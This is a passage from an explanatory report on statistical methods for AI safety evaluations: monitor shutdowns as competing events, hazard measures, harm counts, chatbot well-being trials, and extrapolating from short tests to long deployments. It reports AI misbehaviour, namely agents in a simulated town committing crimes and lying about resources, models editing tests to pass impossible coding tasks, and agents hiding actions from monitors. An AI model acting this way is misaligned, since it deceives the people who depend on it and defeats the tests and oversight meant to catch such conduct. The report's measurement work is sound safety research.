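| How often does a run either cause harm or need stopping? | As events, together with the harms | 24% |

The second row needs a correction because these cut-offs depend on how the run was going. Without it, the Kaplan-Meier estimate would be 4 in 80, or 5%. This estimate becomes more misleading as the monitor gets better at picking out dangerous runs. Restarting the stopped runs, as described earlier, would also work if the evaluator restarted them in an isolated copy of the system with the monitor off.

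ICH calls the approach in the second row a hypothetical strategy. The third row is a composite strategy, which *The estimands framework*, a primer on the guideline, describes as building the intercurrent event into the outcome. Another approach in the guideline, the treatment policy strategy, counts what happens whether or not the intercurrent event occurs. It would suit cases where a supervisor pauses an agent, corrects it and lets it carry on. It can't be used for a permanent shutdown, because there is no later behaviour to count.

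The primer recommends choosing a strategy for each type of event rather than one for the whole study. An evaluation might treat completions as competing events and power cuts as censoring, and report the risk both with and without the monitor. In the example, the monitor lowers the risk of harm from 20% to 4%.

Statisticians haven't settled how to apply the guideline to competing events, which make the outcome impossible. A working group of drug-trial specialists asked ICH for clarification in *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (Fletcher, Wright and colleagues, 2025), which has the same title as the guideline. The group reports "strong but often opposing views" on whether to measure risk only while the outcome is still possible or in a hypothetical world without the competing event. The disagreement arises within research teams as well as with regulators.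 Reporting both figures, clearly labelled, would avoid much of it.

A monitor that only records what an agent does is not a competing event, because it doesn't end runs. Bouke points out that if an agent hides its actions from such a monitor, the same harm occurs but less of it appears in the data, whereas if it hides them from a monitor that can stop it, fewer runs are stopped and more harm can occur.

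### Two kinds of hazard

The hazards in Bouke's model are cause-specific, meaning each is the chance of one kind of ending among the runs still going. Some medical studies instead use the subdistribution hazard, which here would be the chance of harm among all runs that have not yet caused it, including those that have already crashed or finished. A widely used regression method that Jason Fine and Robert Gray published in 1999 is based on this hazard.

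The cause-specific and subdistribution hazards differ greatly for an agent that often crashes. By the start of step 10, about 11 of every 100 runs of agent X are still going, 8 have caused harm and 81 have crashed. The cause-specific hazard is 2% for the runs still going, so we expect about 0.21 harms in that step. The subdistribution hazard divides those 0.21 harms by all 92 runs that have not caused harm, including the crashed ones, which gives 0.23%.

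| Step | X, cause-specific | Y, cause-specific | X, subdistribution | Y, subdistribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 2% | 1% | 0.79% | 0.96% |
| 10 | 2% | 1% | 0.23% | 0.91% |

X's cause-specific hazard of harm is always twice Y's, but by step 10 its subdistribution hazard is only a quarter of Y's. This is because most of X's runs have crashed by then and the subdistribution hazard keeps them in the denominator, not because X's behaviour has improved.

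The subdistribution hazard is useful for predicting how many runs will end in harm, because it directly determines the cumulative incidence. It is a poor measure of whether an update has made an agent safer, because an update that only makes the agent crash more often would also lower it. To judge safety, an evaluator should compare the cause-specific hazards of harm and of every other ending before and after the update.

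The choice of measure can change the conclusion in real trials too. The SAVVY project classified the effect of treatment on 94 adverse events, each with enough cases in both treatment groups, as absent, minor, considerable or major. It used the ratio of Aalen-Johansen risks for one classification and the ratio of cause-specific hazards for the other. The two disagreed for 30 events.

### Crimes and deaths in a simulated town

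*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) put groups of ten AI agents in simulated towns for 15 days. The agents could talk, vote, write and trade. They could also punch each other, steal credits and burn down buildings, although the rules forbade this. Agents had to keep up their energy to survive, and could also die if the others voted to remove them. Four of the towns each used a single model.

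The crime totals in the table come from *Emergence World*, a summary by Emergence AI, the company that ran the experiment. The rates per action come from Akkil and colleagues.

| Model | Crimes | Survival | Crimes per agent-day | Crimes per 100 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | All ten alive after 15 days | 4.6 | 5.3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | All dead by about day 4 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
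| GPT-5-mini | 2 | All dead within 7 days | 0.03 | 0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | All ten alive after 15 days | 0 | 0 |

Gemini's agents committed nearly four times as many crimes as Grok's, but they also had nearly four times as long to commit them. Their crime rates per agent-day were almost the same, based on 150 agent-days for Gemini and about 40 for Grok. The figure of 40 assumes that all ten Grok agents lived for four days. If they died gradually and lived for three days on average, their rate would be 6.1 crimes per agent-day.

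Even equal rates per agent-day wouldn't mean the two models were equally dangerous at the same point in a deployment, because Grok's rate covers only its first days and Gemini's covers the full 15. Akkil and colleagues also give running totals from an AI classifier, which are higher because they include attempts and mentions of crimes. By the fourth date in that record, the classifier had flagged 315 acts in Grok's town and 131 in Gemini's. Gemini's total didn't pass Grok's final total of 414 until the tenth date. A four-day test would therefore have ranked Grok as more harmful than Gemini, the reverse of the 15-day result.

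GPT-5-mini's agents committed only two crimes, but this is clearly a case of failure looking like safety. According to Emergence AI, the agents died because they didn't take the actions they needed to survive. Gemini's town had about 340 times as many crimes as GPT-5-mini's in total, about 160 times as many per agent-day, and 13 times as many per action. GPT-5-mini still looks less prone to crime by all three measures, but its advantage is much smaller after accounting for its inactivity, and two crimes are too few to estimate a precise rate.

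Claude's count of zero is better evidence because all ten of its agents were active for the full 15 days, but it covers only violence, theft and arson. Claude's town also had the most confirmed deception, with 18 cases of agents lying about their resources, typically by claiming to have no credits left.

In a fifth town, with a mixture of all four models, crimes rose steeply and then levelled off at 352. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the behaviour may have reached saturation or that the group may have developed some restraint. A simpler possible explanation is that fewer agents were left to commit crimes, since Emergence AI reports that the total levelled off when seven of the ten died. Two agents were responsible for 91% of the explicit violations in the town, and if they were among the dead, that alone could explain the plateau. Daily figures for crimes per surviving agent would help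 to separate a change in behaviour from a loss of agents.

All these figures come from one representative run per town. Akkil and colleagues ran each setup several times and saw the same broad outcomes, but the numbers varied. The researchers make no statistical claim about which model is best. The agents in a town also react to one another, so ten agents in one town provide much less evidence than ten separate runs would.

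### What changes when an agent can stop

Sometimes an evaluator creates a competing event by giving the agent a new option. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered coding tasks so that the tests contradicted the written instructions. An agent could pass only by cheating, for instance by editing the tests. Each run allowed up to ten submissions, with feedback after each failure.

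In one version of the test, the agent could flag the task for a human, which ended the run immediately. On one set of tasks, this option reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. The effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller. The models were the same in both versions, so a cheating rate depends on both the model and the options the test gives it for ending the run.

GPT-5 may have cheated less only because runs that would have ended in cheating ended in a flag instead, or also because having the option to flag made it less inclined to cheat. Bouke notes that the published totals can't distinguish these explanations, because the study didn't record flags as a separate outcome. Suppose GPT-5's chance of cheating was the same at each of ten submissions. A total of 54% implies a chance of about 7.5% per submission. If the option to flag left that chance unchanged,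 GPT-5 would have had to flag about 76% of the time at each submission to bring total cheating down to 9%. If the option also halved that chance, a flagging rate of 38% would be enough. Recording the submission at which each run ended in a flag or in cheating would show whether the chance of cheating at each submission had fallen among runs that hadn't yet ended.

The number of submissions also mattered. Allowing several submissions instead of one raised the average cheating rate across all the models from 33% to 38%. It also raised success on the original, solvable tasks from 80% to 83%, so a strict limit on attempts reduces legitimate success as well as cheating. Zhong and colleagues recommend the flag partly because it reduced success on solvable tasks only slightly. An evaluator should check this for each agent, since an agent that flagged every task would never cheat but would complete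 no tasks.

A way to stop must also work. In one incident that Bouke reviewed, a model tried to abort its task, but a faulty setup kept the run going, and the model tried to abort seven more times. Its record shows no safe stop, so it looks the same as the record of a model that never tried to stop. Bouke therefore recommends logging every attempt to stop and whether the system allowed it.

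## How should repeated, delayed and gradual harms be counted?

Survival curves and cumulative incidence count only the first harm in each run. Suppose two invoice-paying agents each send money to the wrong account on their first day. One never repeats the mistake, while the other repeats it every day. After 30 days, both have a cumulative incidence of 100%, although the first has made one wrong payment and the second 30. A count can also miss harms that appear only after people stop using a system, and harms such as loneliness that build up gradually rather than occurring at a single moment.

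### The mean cumulative count

The mean cumulative count, M(t), is the average number of harms per run, user or deployment by time t. M(30) is 1 for the first payment agent and 30 for the second. Medical researchers use the same measure for events that can happen to a patient more than once. *Cumulative burden of psychiatric disorders and self-harm across 26 adult cancers* applies it to episodes of self-harm. A count of 0.16 at five years means 16 episodes per 100 patients, not a 16% chance of an episode.

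The mean count and cumulative incidence can rank systems differently. If one agent causes a single harm in 40% of its deployments and another causes ten harms in 10% of its deployments, the first has four times the cumulative incidence, but the second has 2.5 times the mean count (1.0 against 0.4 harms per deployment).

When some deployments end early, the estimate is

M(t) = sum of R(k) × d(k)/n(k) for all k ≤ t.

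Here d(k) is the number of harms at time k, n(k) is the number of deployments still under observation, and R(k) is the estimated chance that a deployment is still running just before k. A deployment stays in n(k) after it causes harm, unlike in the Aalen-Johansen estimate.

Suppose an evaluator plans ten deployments of 10 days each. One agent deletes files without permission on days 2, 5 and 8, and a second does so on day 5. Two others finish their work on day 3. On day 6, a power cut stops four deployments, including the second agent's.

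| Day | Deployments running | What happens | Chance of still running | Added to the mean count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 1 harm | 100% | 100% × 1/10 = 0.1 |
| 3 | 10 | 2 finish | 100% | 0 |
| 5 | 8 | 2 harms | 80% | 80% × 2/8 = 0.2 |
| 6 | 8 | Power cut stops 4 | 80% | 0 |
| 8 | 4 | 1 harm | 80% | 80% × 1/4 = 0.2 |

The mean count at day 10 is 0.5 harms per deployment. This is higher than the raw figure of 0.4 (4 harms in 10 deployments) because it allows for one more harm in the four deployments that the power cut stopped. The cumulative incidence is only 20% because two agents caused all the harm. A company that has to pay for every restored file needs the mean count, while one that would cancel the project after a single deletion needs the cumulative incidence.

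One agent caused three of the four harms, so the estimate depends heavily on whether the sample includes such an agent, as with the mixed town in *Emergence World*. Four harms by two agents are therefore weaker evidence than four harms by four agents. The cancer researchers calculated their margins of error by bootstrapping, or recalculating the estimate on many random resamples of the data. An evaluator who does this should resample whole deployments, not individual harms.

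The evaluator also has to decide what counts as one harm. *Cumulative burden of 144 conditions, critical care hospitalisation and premature mortality* counts acute kidney injury every time it happens, but counts fatty liver disease only once, at onset, because it is a lasting condition. Similarly, an evaluator could count each wrong payment an agent makes, but count a leaked password only once, because it stays leaked however often the agent repeats it. It isn't obvious whether an agent that deletes 1,000 files with one command has caused one harm or 1,000, and the evaluator should decide how to count such cases before seeing the results.

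### Severity

Counting harms gives a misdirected email the same weight as a deleted customer database. Weighting harms by severity avoids this, but the choice of weights can change which system looks safer. The table shows invented counts per 100 deployments over 30 days.

| | Agent P | Agent Q |
|---|---|---|
| Minor harms | 50 | 10 |
| Major harms | 1 | 3 |
| Total, if a major harm counts as 1 | 51 | 13 |
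| Total, if a major harm counts as 10 | 60 | 40 |
| Total, if a major harm counts as 50 | 100 | 160 |

P looks worse than Q if a major harm is less than 20 times as bad as a minor one, and better if it is more than 20 times as bad. An evaluator can weight financial harms by the amount lost. For other harms, the weights are a value judgement, and readers can apply their own only if the evaluator reports each grade of harm separately.

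Heavy weights also make the ranking depend on the rarest harms, which are the hardest to measure. If these counts came from 100 deployments of each agent, they would be very weak evidence that Q causes more major harm. Even if both agents were equally likely to cause it, four major harms would split 3 to 1 or 4 to 0 more than half the time.

### Harms that appear after use has ended

A coding agent can leave a security flaw that attackers exploit months after the job is done, and a chatbot user can act on bad advice weeks after the conversation. These harms occur after use ends, whereas the Australian breach had already happened but gone unnoticed.

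An evaluation therefore needs to specify both a period of use and a period of follow-up. Suppose an agent writes code for 30 days and leaves an exploitable flaw in 10% of deployments. After it finishes, attackers have a 1% chance each day of exploiting any flaw they haven't already exploited. For the same 30 days of work, a count that stops when the agent finishes will show no harm, a count with 90 days of follow-up will show exploited flaws in 6% of deployments, and a count with a year of follow-up will show them in 9.7%.

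Gradual harms need follow-up too, but they have no hazard rate because there is no event to time. Researchers instead measure an outcome such as loneliness on a scale before, during and after use, and compare the average change between groups.

### What trials of chatbot use have found

Most trials of this kind last a month or less. In one, run by researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, 981 people agreed to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine combinations of chatbot (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) and conversation type (open-ended, personal or non-personal). *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) first reported that voice users ended up slightly less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than text users, though not at high levels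 of use. The revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

People who chose to talk to the chatbot for longer were lonelier at the end, even after the researchers adjusted for how lonely they were at the start. But the researchers set only a daily minimum of use, so becoming lonelier may have led people to talk more. Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain the fall.

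A larger French trial did have a comparison group. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik asked one group to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the other group carried on as usual. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that the trial had 12,365 participants and that they found the conversations pleasant. By the end of the month, however, the daily-conversation group was lonelier, less satisfied with life and eating more meals alone than the comparison group. Ratings collected after each conversation would have given the opposite impression.

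*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar contrast from a three-week trial with 1,364 people. Those who talked to a sycophantic chatbot, which actively affirmed their views, felt better after these conversations than those who talked to a neutral one. But over the three weeks they were less satisfied with their real social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent no less time with other people.

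The most detailed comparison of early and late effects is *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. In the study, 2,028 British adults talked every weekday for four weeks to one of five versions of a chatbot, ranging in tone from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. In the first conversation, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference was 4 points. Sadness at the end of conversations rose by about 2 points a week, and slightly faster with the warmer versions. After a month, warmth had made no detectable difference to emotional or social health.

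A single-session test would have greatly overstated the lasting appeal of warmth and missed the growing attachment. But most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when people were about to lose access to the chatbot. The rise may therefore be partly a reaction to the end of the trial, in which case sadness would not climb steadily in a longer trial.

Kirk and colleagues also gave 1,506 other people a single conversation and questioned them a month later. The chatbot's warmth had no detectable effect on their wish for AI companionship. Among people who had regular conversations for a month, the same difference in warmth raised that wish by about 6 points. So following people for a long time after brief use can't replace studying prolonged use.

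### Effects after people stop, or start again

Two trials followed people for weeks after a change in their use of AI. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets (2026)* describes one in which 183 people spent 21 days either chatting daily with an AI companion or playing word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, though a trial of that size would usually miss small effects. A follow-up four weeks later found that the word games were more habit-forming than the companion.

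In the other study, Stanford's *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Over the two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group. Two weeks after the restriction ended, the 14-day group was still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations. It also reported feeling more competent and autonomous, although the groups had not differed significantly on either measure when the restriction ended.

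A trial that ended when the restriction did would have missed those later differences. But the rise from 0.10 to 0.16 could easily be chance, so it doesn't show that the effect grew. The 14-day group also reported using AI less during the follow-up, although usage data from the participants who shared theirs showed no significant difference. The lower loneliness may therefore come partly from lighter use during the follow-up rather than from the earlier break.

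Dropout, a form of censoring, adds more uncertainty. In the Stanford trial, 85.9% of the 14-day group completed the survey at the end of the restriction, but only 74.3% of the one-day group did, perhaps because their bonus for compliance was $5.71 rather than $80. If those who left had become less lonely than those who stayed, by the same amount in both groups, the difference would have to be about 0.85 standard deviations to account for an effect of 0.10, which seems unlikely. If this happened only in the one-day group, a difference of about 0.4 would be enough. Zhao and colleagues got similar results when they gave more weight to participants who resembled those who left, but this method can only correct for differences that the researchers measured.

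Excluding everyone who misses a session has a different drawback, because it leaves only people willing to keep coming back. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind trial of personalised chatbots, excluded anyone who missed one of five consecutive daily conversations, so each day's average covers the same 992 people. It found that their sense of closeness to the AI depended more on repeated exposure than on personalisation.

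### Studies that last six months or a year

Longer studies mostly observe what people choose to do. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to AI characters, and reached 439 of them (37%) about a year later. People with heavier social use at the start tended to have heavier use at follow-up, and heavier users at follow-up had lower well-being and spent less time with others. The researchers adjusted for who responded, but because 63% were missing at follow-up, the results depend heavily on that adjustment. They also measured later use, time with others and later well-being in the same survey, so they can't tell which came first.

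In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) repeatedly surveyed over 2,000 adults in four countries over 12 months. They found, though they urge caution, that a rise in social chatbot use predicted a later rise in loneliness, as measured by a single question. Chatbot use did not predict later changes on a broader measure of social connection, but people who felt less connected later used chatbots more.

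Results from other long studies differ. *Investigating the relationships of ChatGPT usage for various purposes with well-being* followed 3,533 Japanese adults for six months. Those who asked ChatGPT for advice were lonelier at a given time, but the study found no such link between changes in advice-seeking and changes in loneliness. PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* describes a study in which users of the companion chatbot Replika were less lonely than a control group after one, three and five months. The month-long trials give better evidence of cause, but they can't show whether an effect keeps growing, levels off or reverses over a year.

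### Harm per week, per year and per message

Companies with many users often report how common a problem is in a typical week. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". This measures distress among users, not harm by ChatGPT, since many of these people would have been suicidal anyway.

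The weekly figure doesn't reveal how many people are affected over a year. If the same people use ChatGPT every week, then

yearly share = 52 × 0.15% / m,

where m is the average number of weeks in the year in which an affected person shows these signs.

| Weeks with signs per affected person | Share of users affected during the year |
|---|---|
| 52 (always the same people) | 0.15% |
| 12 | 0.65% |
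| 4 | 2.0% |
| 1 (always new people) | 7.8% |

If every user had the same 0.15% chance each week, independently of other weeks, the yearly share would be 7.5%. The actual share is probably much lower, because suicidal crises tend to recur in the same people. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the yearly share or the average number of weeks per affected user. The range also assumes a fixed group of users. If people come and go, more people use the product over the year than in any one week, and the yearly share could even be below 0.15%.

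Detection errors make yearly figures even harder to estimate. OpenAI warns that its system must accept some false alarms to find enough of the real cases. If it wrongly flagged 0.05% of users at random each week, those errors would make up a third of the weekly figure. Over a year, however, they would add up to 2.6% of users, possibly more than the share truly at risk.

A share of messages measures something different from a share of users. OpenAI also estimates that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thinking, but the 0.15% of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, so dividing one figure by the other would be a mistake.

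| Signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |

The share of users is higher than the share of messages because one message in a week is enough to count a user. If people who show signs of attachment send as many messages as everyone else, about one in five of their messages shows those signs, or about one in 15 if they send three times as many. The horizon matters more when users are the unit, because the share who have ever shown signs can only grow over a year, while the share of messages stays at 0.03% as long as behaviour doesn't change.

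### Other causes during a long follow-up

A longer follow-up catches more delayed harm, but also more harm that the AI system didn't cause. Suppose a chatbot causes a depressive episode in 1% of its users within a month and none after that, while other causes add 0.5% every month. The last column shows how many people each group would need for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

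| Follow-up | Chatbot users with an episode | Comparison group | Share of users' episodes due to the chatbot | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.5% | 0.5% | 67% | about 1,550 |
| 12 months | 7% | 6% | 14% | about 9,500 |

The chatbot does the same harm in both rows. But an evaluator who followed only the users for a year would see 7% and could not tell how much of it, if any, the chatbot caused. With a comparison group, the evaluator could still detect the difference of one percentage point after a year, but would need about six times as many people.

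Keeping the groups distinct also becomes harder with time. In the plan for the French trial, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) told the comparison group to continue its usual behaviour, which could include using AI. Over a year, many more of its members might start having personal conversations with chatbots, which would shrink the measured effect even if the effect of each conversation stayed the same. Participants in the Stanford trial were asked to go only two weeks without AI, yet 19% of those in the 14-day group who completed the final survey had broken the rule at least once.

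The result also depends on what the comparison group does. Osmonbekov describes a study in which first-year students texted daily with either a supportive chatbot or a randomly chosen fellow student. Loneliness fell among those with a human partner but not among those with the chatbot. The choice of comparison may also help explain why the French trial found an effect on loneliness while the 21-day trial, whose comparison group played word games, did not.

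## How far can a short test be extrapolated to a long deployment?

Evaluators usually have only hours or weeks to test a system before deciding whether to release it, but they need to know the risk over months or years of use. Often the test finds no harm, and its length then limits what anyone can conclude from it.

### What a test without harm can show

Suppose a system causes harm at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for T hours without causing harm is then e^(−λT), which falls to 5% when λT is about 3. A system with a rate above 3/T would complete a T-hour test without causing harm less than 5% of the time, so an evaluator who sees no harm can conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/T.

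After 1,000 hours without harm, this bound is 0.3% per hour. An agent that ran all year at that rate would cause 26 harms on average, or one every two weeks. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the test can't distinguish these cases. For each deployment length, the table shows the highest risk compatible with a harm-free test.

| Length of deployment | Upper bound on the risk of harm |
|---|---|
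| 1/300 of the test | 1% |
| 1/100 of the test | 3% |
| 1/10 of the test | 26% |
| Same as the test | 95% |
| One year, after a test of 1,000 hours | over 99.9% |

Showing that the yearly risk is below 1% therefore takes about 300 system-years without harm. If one harm occurs during the test, the test needs about 470 system-years. If the evaluator's monitoring catches only half of all harms, even a test with no recorded harm needs about 600 system-years.

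Running 1,000 copies in parallel would produce 300 system-years in about 110 days. But no copy would have run past day 110, so the result applies to the rest of the year only if the hazard doesn't rise with use. Similarly, 100 ten-hour runs total 1,000 hours but provide no evidence about the eleventh hour of a run.

### Precedents from software and driving

Engineers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. A common target for critical aircraft systems is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Demonstrating this on one system would take over 300,000 years of failure-free testing. In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that no statistical method could show in a practical amount of time that software is this reliable. They also considered redundancy, in which several teams write separate versions of a program so that one version's failure does no damage.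 This helps only to the extent that the versions fail independently, and they argued that proving independence at such low failure rates would also take too much testing.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year by asking what a reasonable observer should expect. Someone who starts with little idea of a program's failure rate and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it about an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours, and about a 10% chance of lasting a year. These figures are estimates, whereas the 95% in the table is the highest risk consistent with the data. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that anyone who wants much more confidence needs strong evidence from another source, such as the program's design.

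The best-known application to AI is in driving. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated that self-driving cars would need to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. One of their results, reported in *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, is that the cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to demonstrate with 95% confidence that they match the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. This matches the 3/T bound, since 3 divided by 275 million is 1.09 per 100 million. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles an hour day and night would need over 12 years to drive that far.

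If a self-driving car's true death rate were 20% lower than that of human drivers, it would need over 10 billion miles of driving to have an 80% chance of showing the difference. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test-driving alone before selling the cars.

### What 271 million driverless miles can show

Waymo, which runs taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares its crashes with those average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

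| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected for human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | about 183 | about 1,024 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | about 3 | about 58 | −95% |

The difference in serious crashes is far too large to be chance. Even with only three crashes, the 95% interval for the reduction runs from about 85% to 99%, if we treat the human rate as known. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found a smaller but still large difference for a broader class of crashes. The researchers read the description of each driverless crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68% below the human rate of police-reported crashes.

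Deaths are still too rare to assess separately. According to RAND testimony, the US had 1.12 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2015. At that rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over Waymo's mileage, so even zero deaths would barely be distinguishable from the human record. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles to compare fatal crashes separately.

The same limit applies to individual cities. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes in three cities, but the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

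| City | Miles driven | Serious crashes | Upper bound per million miles | Human rate per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

In Atlanta, the data alone can't rule out a rate higher than that of human drivers. Some of these zeros could also rise, because Waymo marks a crash's severity as unknown until it gets the police report.

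Waymo's record doesn't contradict Kalra and Paddock, because the company gathered these miles mostly by carrying passengers, not by testing before release. The record also doesn't establish that the current software is safe, because it pools the miles from all of Waymo's releases. Dividing the miles between releases would leave too little data on each, and Waymo decides whether a new release is safe enough by other means. The comparison also can't show how the cars would do on motorways, which it leaves out, or in snow, which Waymo's cities get little of.

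### Forecasting from near misses

The 3/T bound treats every harmless attempt alike, including those that nearly ended in harm. A method that also used the near misses could extract more information from the same test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed such a method for language models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measuring exposure by the number of queries users send.

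Jones and colleagues' method starts with each test query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer to that query shows the behaviour in question. Two queries may both get a refusal when asked once, even though one would elicit harmful instructions once in 1,000 tries and the other once in a billion. Estimating such small chances by repeated sampling takes a lot of compute, so in most of their experiments they computed the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes a single pass through the model.

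They then convert each elicitation probability p to a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

and look at the share of queries, S(ψ), that score above each level. Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, gives reasons to expect a straight line among the highest scores:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b.

Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to rarer queries. On such a line, making queries ten times rarer always multiplies log p by the same factor. In the invented example below, a test of 1,000 queries gives the first two rows. The exponent goes from −5 to −3, so the forecast multiplies it by 0.6 for each further row.

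| One query in | Has an elicitation probability of at least | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10^−5, or 0.001% | Test |
| 1,000 | 10^−3, or 0.1% | Test |
| 10,000 | 10^−1.8, or 1.6% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 10^−1.08, or 8.3% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 10^−0.65, or 22% | Forecast |

If the model answered each of the 1,000 test queries once, it would almost certainly do no harm. But in a deployment of 100,000 queries, the most dangerous query would probably have about a one in 12 chance of eliciting the harmful behaviour.

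To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with the results on much larger samples, mostly of 10,000 to 90,000. As a baseline, they fitted a normal distribution to all the test scores instead of a line to the top ten. The table converts their average errors from a logarithmic scale to multiples.

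| Quantity forecast | Average error, top-ten method | Average error, baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst query | 50-fold | 250-fold |
| Share of queries above a set elicitation probability | 6- to 7-fold | 2,000- to 11,000-fold |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer | 20-fold | 300-fold |

Forecasts for the worst query were off by a factor of 50 on average, but 72% were within a factor of ten. The other 28% raised the average, missing by a mean of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. Most of these misses probably involved tiny probabilities, since the average absolute error was below two percentage points. Forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were more accurate, with 86% within a factor of ten.

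In a smaller but more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key piece of dangerous information. On average, the forecasts for the worst query were off by a factor of only 1.5. But larger probabilities leave less room for errors by a large factor, and the forecasts were right only 75% of the time about whether the worst query's chance of producing the information would exceed 50%.

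These results support forecasts for deployments with roughly 100 to 1,000 times as many queries as the test, provided both draw queries from the same source. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries, but they could not check this. The method extrapolates to more queries rather than longer runs, so it can't predict whether an agent will become more dangerous in its third month.

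### Later tests of the forecasts

The method has since done worse on real users' queries. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied it to toxic prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and scored the chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all 11 models they tested. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, the forecast was about 60 times too low, though the simulated deployment was only eight times as large as the test.

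Schwarzer and Niekum divide the error into three parts. The first is random noise, which tends to make forecasts from ten scores too high. This fits the results of Jones and colleagues, whose forecasts for the worst query were too low only 34% of the time. The second arises when the highest scores don't follow a straight line. The third arises when the deployment contains a rare kind of query that the test lacks, which makes forecasts too low. If one prompt in 100 million makes a model comply with a request it should refuse, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none, and a line fitted to the other prompts' scores can't predict the about 100 such prompts in a deployment of ten billion.

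Jones and colleagues generated all the queries on a topic from one set of instructions, so their test sets probably missed fewer kinds of query than a sample of real users' prompts would. An evaluator who samples real traffic should therefore expect more underestimates than Jones and colleagues found.

Better estimates of the elicitation probabilities would remove another weakness, the reliance on one specific harmful answer. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) make such estimates by importance sampling in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They alter a copy of the model so that it gives harmful answers more often, sample from the copy, and weight each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model is to give it. If half the copy's answers are harmful, and the original is 5,000 times less likely to give each of them, the original's risk of giving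 a harmful answer is 0.5/5,000, or one in 10,000. The method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than asking the original model repeatedly, but it requires access to the model's weights.

Their results also show that testing only one answer per query can miss many of the queries that a model will answer harmfully if asked repeatedly. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful queries when asked once, always picking the most likely next word. With 10,000 random samples per query, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the queries and Qwen to 64%.

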